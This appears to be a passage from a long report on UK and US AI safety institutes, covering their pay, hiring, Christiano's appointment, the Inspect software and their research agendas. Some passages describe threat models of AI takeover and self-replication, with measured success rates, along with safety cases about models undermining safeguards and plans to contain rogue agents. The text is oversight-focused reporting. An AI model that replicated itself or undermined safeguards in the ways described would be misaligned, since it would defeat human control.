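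IBTimes UK gave no figure for shares, though they seem to make up most of the pay gap for senior people. The Star reported that many UK AISI staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A salary of $445,000 would be only part of such a package, so the rest must have come from shares and bonuses. Very high pay also predates ChatGPT. The Stack cites a 2018 *New York Times* report that OpenAI was paying some researchers more than $1 million.

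### The cost of a two-year term

The financial cost of a term at UK AISI is twice the yearly difference in cash pay, plus unvested equity, meaning shares that the lab has promised but that the researcher loses by leaving before a set date.

A senior researcher who moved from the top of OpenAI's band to level 7 at UK AISI would go from $445,000, about £331,000 at The Star's exchange rate, to £145,000. The researcher would lose £186,000 a year in cash, or £372,000 over two years. Giving up £1 million of unvested shares as well would raise the total cost to £1.37 million, or to £2.37 million if the shares doubled in value during those two years.

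The £1 million is an assumption, so the table also gives a lower figure and one derived from Hogarth's estimate. Ten times £145,000 is £1.45 million a year. If £331,000 of that is salary, the remaining £1.12 million a year must be shares, which comes to £2.24 million over two years.

| Unvested equity given up | Cash gap over two years | Total cost | Total cost if the equity doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
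| £500,000 | £372,000 | £872,000 | £1.37 million |
| £1 million | £372,000 | £1.37 million | £2.37 million |
| £2.24 million | £372,000 | £2.61 million | £4.85 million |

Doubling is a cautious assumption by recent standards. Anthropic's valuation doubled almost eight times between early 2023 and May 2026, or roughly once every five months. An individual's shares rise more slowly than the company's valuation, because each funding round creates new shares for investors. Shares can also fall. If the £1 million halved in value, the cost would be only £872,000.

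The example probably overstates the cash gap for people already in London, where labs tend to pay less than in California. It leaves out tax, which takes a larger share of the higher salary, and the British pension contribution, which is worth about £43,000 over the two years. A leave of absence could reduce the loss if the lab lets shares continue to vest. Some researchers also have to sell shares they already own, as Hogarth did and as Collin Burns reportedly did with his Anthropic equity when he joined the American institute in 2026. They lose nothing on the day of the sale but miss any later rise in the price.

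Many other recruits give up less by joining. A postdoctoral researcher who joins at level 4, for example, has no shares to lose and probably gets a pay rise.

### What the institutes offer instead

The British institute's adverts offer a large computing budget, influence over government policy, and freedom to pursue research "without product pressure". Staff can publish and work with outside researchers. They also get early access to models from several labs, whereas a lab's safety team mostly sees only its own company's unreleased systems. The June advert lists access to written reasoning from several labs' models, which would let a researcher compare how easy each model is to monitor. However, according to The Star, the companies don't tell the institute how they train their best models. A researcher who stays at a lab can learn this about at least that lab's models.

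The EU AI Office can offer its staff the legal power to demand information from companies and, if necessary, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The British and American institutes rely on the companies' agreement.

Hiring speed is harder to compare. UK AISI asks technical applicants for a CV and a short statement, followed by one or two skills tests and two to four interviews, which is similar to a lab's process. American direct hiring skips the ranking stage, but candidates must still pass a drug test, and new hires must file a confidential financial report within 30 days of starting. In Brussels, applications for the 2024 round closed on 27 March and interviews were likely to run from late spring to autumn, too long a wait for someone with a lab offer open for two weeks.

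### Whether pay limits hiring

The Star called recruitment at UK AISI "a challenge" and discussed pay straight afterwards. In the United States, NIST's statement that it has a severe shortage of candidates is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agency needs such a shortage to use direct-hire authority and the phrase is partly a legal formula. No institute seems to have published its offer acceptance rate or a survey of the people who turned it down, either of which would be much better evidence.

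Vacancy listings suggest that the institutes can usually fill their posts. In late November 2026 AISI listed no open technical roles. Two months earlier, two teams at the American institute, including the one that assesses frontier models, were not hiring either, according to NIST (2026). Employers that pay too little to attract anyone usually keep their adverts open. AISI grew from one technical researcher to over 100 in three years, and its top salary stayed the same for at least the last part of that period.

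The British and American institutes have almost identical top salaries, but the British one has more than three times as many staff. This is partly because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work, but the budgets probably explain more of the difference. The Star put the American institute's 2026 funding at about $10 million, enough to pay only about 50 people at its highest salary, with nothing left for benefits or computing.

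Several people who work on government hiring also doubt that salary is the main obstacle. Ellie O'Shea, a recruiter at Trident Search, told The Stack in 2023 that a move into government wouldn't necessarily be about money, and that many of the people she spoke to wanted to use their skills to help others. She thought the lack of up-to-date technology might put some of them off. Representative Sara Jacobs, speaking to NBC News in support of a bill on government AI hiring, accepted that the government would never match industry "on salary or indoor climbing gyms", but argued that an easier application process would still bring in people who want fulfilling work. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, writes that policymakers get few briefings because the government lacks expert capacity, and that the American institute has the mandate to fill that gap but not the means. Mahmood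 blames slow hiring and the rules on selling investments as well as pay caps.

Known departures don't establish whether pay was a factor. Leung gave personal reasons for leaving her full-time jobs. By late November 2026 AISI was calling Irving its former chief scientist, but that description alone doesn't show whether he left over pay.

Pay probably affects who joins more than how many do. An institute can fill a team with academics, engineers and recent graduates at £95,000 each and still be unable to hire the few people who have led the training of a frontier model. Those few have the most unvested equity, and in a rising market leaving costs them more each year even if the government salary stays the same. The British institute can attract some people with lab experience, since its 2026 adverts mention alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. These people may have already made their money,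 had little equity to lose, or cared enough about the work to accept the loss, but it is unclear from the adverts which was the case.

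## Paul Christiano's appointment at the US institute in 2024

Paul Christiano, the American institute's best-known recruit of 2024, did not have to give up a lab salary to join. He had left OpenAI three years earlier and had since run a nonprofit whose evaluation team tested unreleased models before governments did. His appointment still caused a dispute. The published criticism concerned his belief that AI might end in catastrophe and his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. It hardly addressed his ties to the companies he would be testing.

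### Christiano's career before the appointment

Christiano has a mathematics degree from MIT and a doctorate in computer science from Berkeley. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he joined OpenAI in 2017 and eventually ran its team on language-model alignment, which means making the models do what their developers and users intend.

At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones, and developers train a separate "reward model" to predict those choices. The developers then adjust the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF began as safety research, but companies also use it to turn models that continue text into commercial chatbots. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* lists whether he regrets inventing RLHF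 as a topic.

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to do theoretical work at his own Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's evaluation team, now METR, tested GPT-4 and found it "ineffective" at autonomous replication, meaning copying itself and continuing to run without human help, according to an April 2024 Ars Technica article reproduced on NewsBlur. Christiano argued at the time that testers should push models hard, because he thought underestimating a model was a much larger risk than causing an accident during a test.

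ARC's evaluation team became one of the first partner organisations of the British Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, when Christiano joined the taskforce's advisory board. The American announcement of his appointment doesn't mention his advisory role, so it is unclear whether he gave it up.

By April 2024, Christiano's closest formal tie to a lab was to Anthropic, whose board had chosen him as one of the first five members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members have no financial interest in the company. The trust receives notice of major corporate decisions and elects some of the directors. At the time it elected one of five and was due to elect three by November 2024, so its members would soon help choose most of the board. Christiano resigned from the trust before he took the government post, he told a reporter by email for TIME's *How Anthropic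 Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

Christiano had worked at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the two had once lived together, according to Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*. A photograph in TIME's article shows them at an OpenAI whiteboard in 2017 with Geoffrey Irving, who started at UK AISI in the same month that Christiano started at the American institute. By 2024, Amodei was running a frontier lab, and Christiano and Irving held senior posts at government bodies that tested such labs' models.

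### The announcement of 16 April 2024

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Joe Biden, added five people to the institute's leadership on 16 April 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. They joined Elizabeth Kelly, the director, and Elham Tabassi, the chief technology officer. Christiano became head of AI safety, responsible for designing and running tests of frontier models, especially for "capabilities of national security concern". He was also to contribute guidance on such tests and on ways to reduce the risks found. Kelly led the institute, although TIME described Christiano as its leader.

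The U.S. Department of Commerce published a short career history for each of the five:

| Person | Role | Previous employers |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Alignment Research Center; OpenAI |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | University of Southern California; University of Maryland; DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies for defence and intelligence |
| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Economic Development Administration, part of the Department of Commerce; Inter-American Foundation |
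| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford University, on public service leave |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy; NIST; Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped to found |

Christiano was the only one of the five leaders who had worked at a frontier lab, and the only one whose announced duties included testing models. The institute therefore relied on lab experience for its main technical task more than a count of its leadership team suggests. He also counts as a nonprofit recruit, since he came to the government from ARC.

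The department's account of Christiano's career leaves out his seat on the Anthropic trust and does not mention whether he would recuse himself from decisions in which he had an interest. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed access agreements with the institute that August. His years at OpenAI and his seat on the trust had given him useful knowledge of both companies, but they were also why a reader might have wanted to know about any recusals.

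### The objections at NIST

In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was announced, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees were threatening to resign over it. They feared that his association with effective altruism and longtermism, a related view that gives priority to the distant future, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Many people who hold these views consider preventing an AI catastrophe a top priority, which critics say draws attention away from bias, misinformation and ordinary security failures.

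The claims about staff all came from unnamed people. VentureBeat cited at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation, but didn't say whether they worked at NIST. One of them alleged that the department had rushed the hire through without anyone knowing until that day. VentureBeat also reported that the choice "was said to come directly from" Raimondo, without attributing this to anyone. It asked Raimondo, Kelly and Christiano for comment and had received no answer when it published.

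After the announcement, Ars Technica looked for signs of a walkout and found no public statement from any NIST employee considering one. The Department of Commerce doesn't comment on its staffing, so a quiet resignation could have gone unnoticed. Some scientists were plausibly unhappy, given the complaints made to a reporter, but no named person has confirmed the threats to resign.

Christiano's links to effective altruism are easier to establish. By 2021 he was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in the movement, and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. In December 2023, before his appointment, members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST had not announced a competitive process for research grants connected to the institute. They were mainly concerned about a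 possible grant to RAND, a think tank that VentureBeat describes as tied to the AI industry and effective altruism. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was another of Anthropic's five original trustees.

To a critic, this looked like one small circle of people advising the labs, running the think tanks and now joining the regulator's technical arm, but the small size of the field explains much of the overlap. Donors sympathetic to effective altruism had funded a good deal of the early research on AI risk, and in early 2024 very few people outside the labs had led a test of an unreleased frontier model. Ruling out anyone with links to the movement would have left a government seeking that experience with even fewer candidates.

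Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the appointment on the record. Biden's executive order on AI had told NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for those tasks. This seems right for testing models but less obviously right for weapons, because Christiano is a computer scientist and would have needed chemists and biologists. Kaushik also thought the quick hire deserved praise because the order's deadlines required one.

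But Kaushik sympathised with the NIST scientists too. The agency had always done "methodical measurement research that is highly grounded", he told VentureBeat, and it now had to set up tests for hypothetical risks. He wanted the institute to use NIST's existing strengths without remaking the agency's mission. He said that Raimondo should reconsider if she would lose several star scientists over one appointment. His worry about measurement is more substantial than the complaint about a movement. NIST's reputation depends on results that other laboratories can repeat, while a model's score can depend on how skilfully the tester prompts it. Any head of testing would have faced that problem, whatever their beliefs about the long-term future.

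Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, blamed the appointment on the executive order, which she told Ars Technica had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". She wanted the agency to study what people do with automation, and she objected that talk of AI safety "takes people out of the picture".

### The 50% estimate

Much of the coverage, including SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024), reported that Christiano had once predicted a 50% chance that AI development would end in doom for humanity. SiliconANGLE's headline also called him an AI "doomer". The figure comes from the Bankless podcast episode *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023). He gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, then said that overall it might be nearer to 50-50 "shortly after you have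 AI systems that are human level". The 50-50 estimate therefore applied only if such systems arrived, and it included outcomes other than that takeover.

In a post on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, Christiano defined "powerful AI" as systems good enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Christiano's estimate in 2023 | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems take over | 22% | 15% for systems that people build; 7% for later systems that AI builds |
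| Most humans die within 10 years of the arrival of powerful AI | 20% | 11% through an AI takeover; 9% through other causes, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same 10 years | 46% | 22% for a takeover; 9% for extinction without one; 15% for other lasting mistakes |

The 46% in the last row is the "50-50" from the podcast. It is about four times his estimate of the chance that an AI takeover would kill most people within ten years. Of the other 35 points, 15 are for lasting mistakes without a takeover, 9 are for extinction from other causes, and about 11 are for takeovers that most people survive, for example in a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values. Christiano expected such a world to be pretty bad, but thought it might not be objectively terrible.

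Christiano's estimates also took account of people's efforts to prevent these outcomes. In discussing the post, he guessed that the 15% chance of a takeover by AI systems that people build would rise to about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. Someone who believes prevention might reduce the risk that much has an obvious reason to work on testing.

Timnit Gebru, who founded an AI research institute after Google fired her from its ethics team, wrote that Christiano had made the numbers up. Christiano had conceded much of this in the post, calling the figures best guesses that changed from day to day. He said that only the 15% estimate related to his day job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that one. Nobody in the argument was treating the numbers as measurements, so the remaining question was whether a person who held such views could run a fair test. A test of whether a model can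 break into a computer gives the same result whatever the tester thinks about extinction. Beliefs matter more when an official decides which dangers to test for first, and Christiano's job gave him some influence over that.

The label "doomer" also suggests policies Christiano didn't support. He promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a company commits to specific safeguards as its models become more capable, or to a pause if the safeguards aren't ready. Before joining the government, he thought the risk at the time was low enough for companies to continue, provided they had a good plan for detecting and reacting to increases. He also warned that even very good policies of this kind would not remove the risk.

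He had become more worried by September 2026. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of 2023, which counted from the arrival of powerful AI. His judgement of the industry had changed more clearly. He no longer thought it was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, partly because he thought AI systems might soon automate AI research and speed up their own improvement.

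### Work under two administrations

VentureBeat described Christiano's post as non-political, so he didn't automatically have to leave when Donald Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, but his job was still at risk. In February, NIST's probationary employees, who were in the trial period after a federal appointment, were expecting the administration to fire them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's staff were on probation, and Christiano had been there for only ten months. Axios described the institute as already "gutted".

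That proved too pessimistic, because the institute continued and became CAISI in June. But a lab researcher considering a job there could now see that a government might dismiss its recruits in their first year. Someone who gave up unvested shares to take such a job would not get them back if dismissed.

Christiano stayed on and at some point became a senior technical adviser. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026, credits him with experience "spanning two administrations". It describes his government work as evaluating frontier models, including capabilities with national security implications, and finding ways to reduce the associated risks. This is almost the same as his 2024 job description, which suggests that the focus of his work stayed the same under the Trump administration, even though the administration had taken "safety" out of the institute's name. But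 the foundation was introducing its own new board member, and it names no particular test that he designed or ran. Its account supports the general claim that he worked on evaluations, but it isn't enough to judge how much he shaped them.

News reports differ on whether he had left the government by then. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) referred to his government service in the past tense, and Financial News wrote that he had left CAISI but still advised a safety office in the Department of Commerce. The foundation, which had the most reason to get his status right, described him as a current adviser at CAISI who would recuse himself from some of its work. The reports probably differ because he had stopped leading the safety work but kept a smaller advisory role.

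### The rest of the technical staff

Christiano is the only well-documented example of a former lab employee on the institute's technical staff in 2024. The April announcement names only members of the leadership, so it doesn't show what share of the people running the tests came from labs, universities or nonprofits.

Fortune's detail about probation suggests that the institute found most of its people outside NIST. A scientist who had moved from another part of the agency would normally have finished probation years before, so if most of the staff were still on it in February 2025, most were probably new to the federal government. Kaushik had hoped that the institute would use the best measurement scientists and build on what NIST already did well, and some of the newcomers may have been such scientists.

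The team was also small. In March 2024 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, announced up to $10 million to set up the institute, and two years later it still had less than a third of the British institute's staff. In a technical team of 30, each lab alumnus would make up about 3% of the staff, so missing even one would halve an estimate based on Christiano alone. Guest researchers on other employers' payrolls also make the count harder.

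## Testing tools and research agendas from 2024

The British institute has published much more of its work than the American one, including its main testing software, a research agenda and a long series of findings. This makes it easier to check how far a recruit's background determines what an institute studies. The British institute's former chief scientist has also described how some of the work began.

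### Inspect, the institute's testing software

JJ Allaire, who created UK AISI's most widely used product, Inspect, came from outside the frontier labs. He had founded RStudio (now Posit), a company whose programming tools are popular with statisticians. According to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025), he developed Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, which released the code for anyone to use in spring 2024.

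A test in Inspect has three parts. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for marking. The solver gets an answer from the model and can be a single prompt or an agent that uses tools over many steps. The scorer marks the answers by matching text or asking a model to judge them.

The online guide to UK AISI's *Inspect* software includes a small example based on the Sally-Anne test, which measures whether a person can tell that someone else holds a false belief. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio and there is a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for it. The correct answer is "pantry". If the question were about Noah, who didn't see the move, the answer would be "bucket", and a model that only tracked the sweater's location would get it wrong.

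The solver in this example prompts the model to reason step by step, then to criticise and improve its answer. The answers tend to be long, so the scorer uses a model to mark them. This takes about a dozen lines of code. To test another company's model, the user only has to change the model's name in the command that starts the test.

Keeping the questions, solver and marking separate helps with elicitation, because a tester can change only the solver and see how much the score moves. The marking is a weak point, since a model that marks answers can also be wrong. In mid-2025 UK AISI published a statistical method for checking how reliable such markers are, one of the many tools listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*.

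By June 2025 the institute was using Inspect for nearly all its automated tests, and Husain listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Grok among the other users. Apollo Research replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Its *Apollo is adopting Inspect* praised Allaire's team for answering complex questions within hours and often adding features by the next morning. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect. Manifund's *Inspect Evals*, written by the maintainers of Inspect's companion collection of ready-made tests, says the American institute uses that collection. It had more than 200 tests by June 2026, when AISI counted over 240 contributors to Inspect itself.

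Most of these claims come from people with a reason to promote Inspect, and they don't show how heavily each lab relies on it. Apollo and METR are the clearest cases because both explained what they had replaced or built. Allaire co-founded a nonprofit, Meridian Labs, in 2025, and became a visiting researcher at the American institute, according to *Joseph J. Allaire*, a copy of his Wikipedia biography. Both governments therefore got some of their testing expertise from a maker of programming tools.

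Inspect also comes with tests that other organisations designed, including hacking challenges from Google DeepMind, so an institute can use a lab's ideas without hiring anyone from the lab. Deborah Raji, an AI ethicist at Mozilla, welcomed Inspect's release as a "testament to the power of public investment" in tools for AI accountability, according to TechRepublic's *U.K.’s AI Safety Institute Launches Open-Source Testing Platform*. The software isn't limited to any subject. A test for racial bias would need only a different dataset and scorer, so the institute's priorities are easier to see in the tests it chose to write.

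### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The institute first focused its testing on weapons and hacking. In May 2024 it published results on models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, how well they worked as agents, and how well their safeguards held up. Irving recalls that this kind of testing was already most of the technical work when he arrived in April, so he can't have been the source of it. The idea could have come from Hogarth, who had put national security first from the start, from GCHQ's director, who was advising him, or from the evaluation team at Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), an early partner.

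ARC's influence is probably clearest in the tests for autonomous replication, which ARC had tried on GPT-4 in 2023. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (2025) explains that the institute divided the ability into smaller skills and wrote 50 tasks to measure them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the success rate on its replication tests at 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025. The institute had not yet seen a model try to replicate spontaneously.

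Other parts of government contributed more to the cyber tests. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which belongs to GCHQ, and the Laboratory for AI Security Research helped the institute identify the most worrying attacks. The institute then worked out which abilities a model would need to carry out those attacks and wrote tests for those abilities. By May 2025 it had more than 80 automated cyber tests, the hardest of which required roughly an expert's skill. Cyber and AI specialists also work with each model by hand to see how far it can get and how little human help it needs.

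For criminal misuse, the institute worked with the Home Office, law enforcement and national security officials. With government partners, it wrote questions that a criminal might ask, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without the auditors noticing. It reworded and repeated the questions to make a large dataset, put them to a range of models, and had another model sort the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals. The institute acknowledged that these tests covered only single text questions and measured whether a model complied. They didn't establish whether a criminal would get further with the model than with a search engine, so the institute planned studies to compare the two.

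Police and intelligence officers already knew which crimes and attacks mattered, and the technical staff turned that knowledge into this second group of tests, so the ideas did not have to come from former lab employees.

### Safety cases

Irving brought the next line of work, safety cases, with him, or at least started it soon after he arrived. By October 2024 he was spending most of his time on it. While deciding whether to join, he had asked what he would work on if the institute already had evaluations covered. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics.

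A safety case is a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each one with evidence. The simplest kind relies on a model's inability to do harm. For example, a developer might argue that its model won't enable a serious cyberattack because such an attack requires certain skills, tests show that the model lacks them, and the tests were good enough to have found them. The last step depends on how well testers elicit the model's skills, so careless testing can make a dangerous model look safe.

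An inability argument no longer holds once the model acquires the dangerous skills it was said to lack. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards will prevent misuse, which requires evidence from people who have tried to defeat them. For a still more capable model, the developer also has to show that the model won't undermine those safeguards. Irving's team wanted to map out arguments for all these levels of capability, including models more advanced than any that existed.

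The institute announced the programme in August 2024, four months after Irving started. In November it published a template for inability arguments about hacking, and the following February it released papers on how safety cases could help companies carry out their safety frameworks. An example covering safeguards against misuse followed in May 2025. Irving writes in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that "we started the Safety Case Team" shortly after he joined and that safety cases took up most of his research advising at first. The timing fits his account, but researchers elsewhere were also writing about safety cases for AI in 2024, so the institute might have taken up the subject without him.

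The Safety Case Team later split into several teams because, according to Irving, risks already present call for different work from risks that may never appear. Developers broadly agree on how someone might misuse a model to make a biological weapon, and they have safeguards that the institute can test directly. They disagree about whether people could lose control of an AI system. When the institute began to study how to oversee models that might not be trustworthy, no developer had protections for this, so its researchers had to simulate them.

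Irving, who came from an AI lab, also helped to shape government policy. Within days of joining, he was helping to get the technical wording right in the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at the May 2024 summit. Those promises included publishing safety frameworks of the kind his team later wrote about.

### Alignment and the £27 million fund

Irving's interest in alignment goes back to his time at OpenAI, where he, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In this method, two AI systems argue before a human judge, who needs to follow only the step in dispute, and training rewards the system that wins. The method relies on the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one.

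Resolution, the nonprofit Irving founded in 2026, acknowledges a gap between the theory and practice of debate. A proof might show that honest argument is the best strategy for both sides, but this is useless if ordinary training never leads the models to that strategy. Resolution aims to combine the mathematics of debate with research on what neural networks learn.

When Irving left DeepMind, he expected to give up technical safety research and advise on policy. He thought most of the safety research he would have wanted to do belonged inside the labs because they had the scale and the access to frontier models. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". In his view, companies' safety teams have settled on a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly through groupthink, and independent researchers can try others. His career is partial evidence against the claim that lab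 recruits bring a lab's agenda with them. He brought ideas from his earlier jobs, but his later work in government was partly a reaction against how the labs do research.

In July 2025 UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers outside the institute. The fund started with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, averaging about £450,000. Recipients could also get computing time and advice from the institute's alignment researchers.

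OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed, as did the Canadian and Australian institutes and several philanthropic funders. The seven-member advisory board consisted mostly of academics, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser. One of the academics, Zico Kolter, also sat on OpenAI's board, and another member, Sydney Levine, worked at Google DeepMind.

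The government had promised to open the second round in summer 2026, but it did not open on schedule. In March, the institute still expected to open it that summer, according to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the institute planned other academic grants.

Irving's departure is an obvious possible cause of the delay. He moved back to the San Francisco area for family reasons but remained an adviser to the institute. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, from the institute's alignment team, co-founded Resolution with him, and more of the team followed. The institute had lost several of the people who ran the fund, though budget decisions or the work of managing the first 60 grants could also explain the delay.

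Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant for alignment worth about £120 million, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls this the largest ever AI safety grant from the donor, which was formerly called Open Philanthropy. The institute still covers alignment, but much of its expertise is now at a private nonprofit in Berkeley.

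### Bias, consumer harm and the change of name

The institute has paid much less attention to the harms AI already causes in ordinary use, such as discrimination in hiring or lending. No post title in its blog index from February 2024 to October 2026 mentions bias. Its May 2025 research agenda covers six areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could help people make weapons), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Discrimination could fit under societal resilience, but the institute doesn't make it a priority.

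The institute has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people, tested whether they misinform voters, and measured their tendency to flatter users. In June 2026 it released a five-language test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, came to lead a team suited to these subjects, and his academic background seems to matter at least as much here as anyone's career at an AI lab. The institute also gave outside researchers 20 grants for work on systemic safety. It treats fraud, a consumer harm, as a form of crime.

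In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also said that the institute's work wouldn't change. The two statements are compatible because the institute had published little about bias before the announcement. Rumman Chowdhury, the recruit most associated with social harms, had stepped aside a year earlier. The change mostly made an existing omission official policy, which made it harder to reverse.

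UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* reported more emphasis on technical solutions, including alignment and methods for keeping AI systems under control, although the word "security" might have suggested that the institute would drop speculative risks and concentrate on hackers and terrorists. The Alignment Project followed five months after the name change. Its published goals are to prevent AI systems from taking actions that pose "risks to our collective security" and to design systems that don't attempt such actions. These goals describe the alignment problem in the language of national security, and Irving's team could keep working on it.

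Cyber work did become more prominent later. No post in the institute's blog index from 2024 or 2025 has "cyber" in its title, while ten from the first ten months of 2026 do. Titles are a crude measure, since the institute already had dozens of cyber tests by then. Still, a change caused by the new name should have appeared in 2025. The models' growing cyber abilities are a better explanation. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the length of cyber task that AI systems could complete alone was doubling about every eight months in late 2025. By May 2026 the institute had found that the doubling time was getting shorter and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

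### Who sets the agenda

The backgrounds of the institute's staff explain some of its projects better than they explain which risks it chose to study. One senior recruit, who was free to start new work, shaped its work on safety cases and its alignment fund. The institute had decided to concentrate on weapons, hacking and loss of control before he joined, and it kept that focus after he left. Former lab employees may still have influenced that decision from outside the staff, since Christiano was an adviser. But several other groups could also direct the institute's work, and some could overrule its researchers.

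Ministers are the most obvious influence on the institute's research agenda. They excluded bias from it. In October 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, asked the institute to work with the NCSC and the culture department on ways to contain AI agents that go out of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In February 2026, a pilot study on productivity accompanied a new government unit on the future of work. Ministers also react to the institute's results. Irving writes that its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model spread widely through the government, so when a minister asks for more cyber research, the idea may have come partly from the institute.

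The security agencies' role is harder to judge because much of their work with the institute is secret. The research agenda gives no details about dual-use science, and the institute says it can't publish the full scope of its methods and objectives. The public record therefore probably understates the agencies' influence, and it may also understate how much of the chemical and biological work depends on defence scientists rather than AI researchers.

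The Treasury pays for most of this. Mint's *AI oversight* put the government's 2025 funding for the institute at £240 million. When ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026, they justified the wider package by citing "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats", according to The Straits Times. This gives the institute a reason to produce results on those subjects if it wants further funding. Companies' money matters less because it went through the alignment fund to outside researchers. OpenAI's contribution could have affected which projects won, but Mia Glaese, a research vice-president there, said that the company wanted independent teams to test "different assumptions and approaches". Funding such work would do little to steer alignment research towards OpenAI's own methods.

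The labs have more influence through control of access to their models. The institute tests their unreleased models by voluntary agreement, and in 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new ones from British testers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Irving says that work requiring large-scale training or full access to a frontier model's internals is easiest inside a company. This pushes an outside institute towards tests that need only a finished model. The institute can always study models that anyone can download, and in 2026 it published several comparisons of these with the labs' closed models.

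Institutes with fewer lab alumni have somewhat different priorities, as one would expect if hiring from labs leads an institute to study catastrophic risks. Japan's institute published an evaluation guide in September 2024 that covered fairness, privacy and misinformation as well as security. India's national AI programme had chosen projects on reducing bias and explaining AI decisions before it announced its institute. But the comparison is rough, because neither country had Britain's early access to unreleased frontier models, which also gave their institutes more reason to study AI systems in everyday use.

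Christiano was the only lab alumnus among the American institute's announced leaders in 2024, yet the institute tested for cyber, biological and chemical risks under both Biden and Trump, much as the British institute did. Both governments wanted their institutes to work on national security, which seems a simpler explanation for the similar testing than the handful of people each institute had hired from the labs.

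Australia and Canada fit neither pattern neatly. Both countries' institutes paid into the Alignment Project, although Canada's relies mainly on academics. Australia's May 2026 agreement with Britain covers the use of AI in cyberattacks and in defending against them, according to DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Canada's renewed agreement gives priority to security standards, information-sharing and evaluation methods, according to the text reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. Because these are joint documents, they may show Britain's priorities as much as its partners'. An earlier exercise, in July 2025, involved more of the network and tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud or cyberattacks. Leaks and fraud are closer to the harms that ordinary users face.

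## How the institutes obtained unreleased models from 2023

The British and American institutes lack the EU AI Office's legal powers, so they have needed a company's consent for every pre-release test. One possible reason companies consented is that the institutes had hired people the companies already knew. The dates and terms on which companies handed over their models only partly support this idea.

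### The promises of 2023

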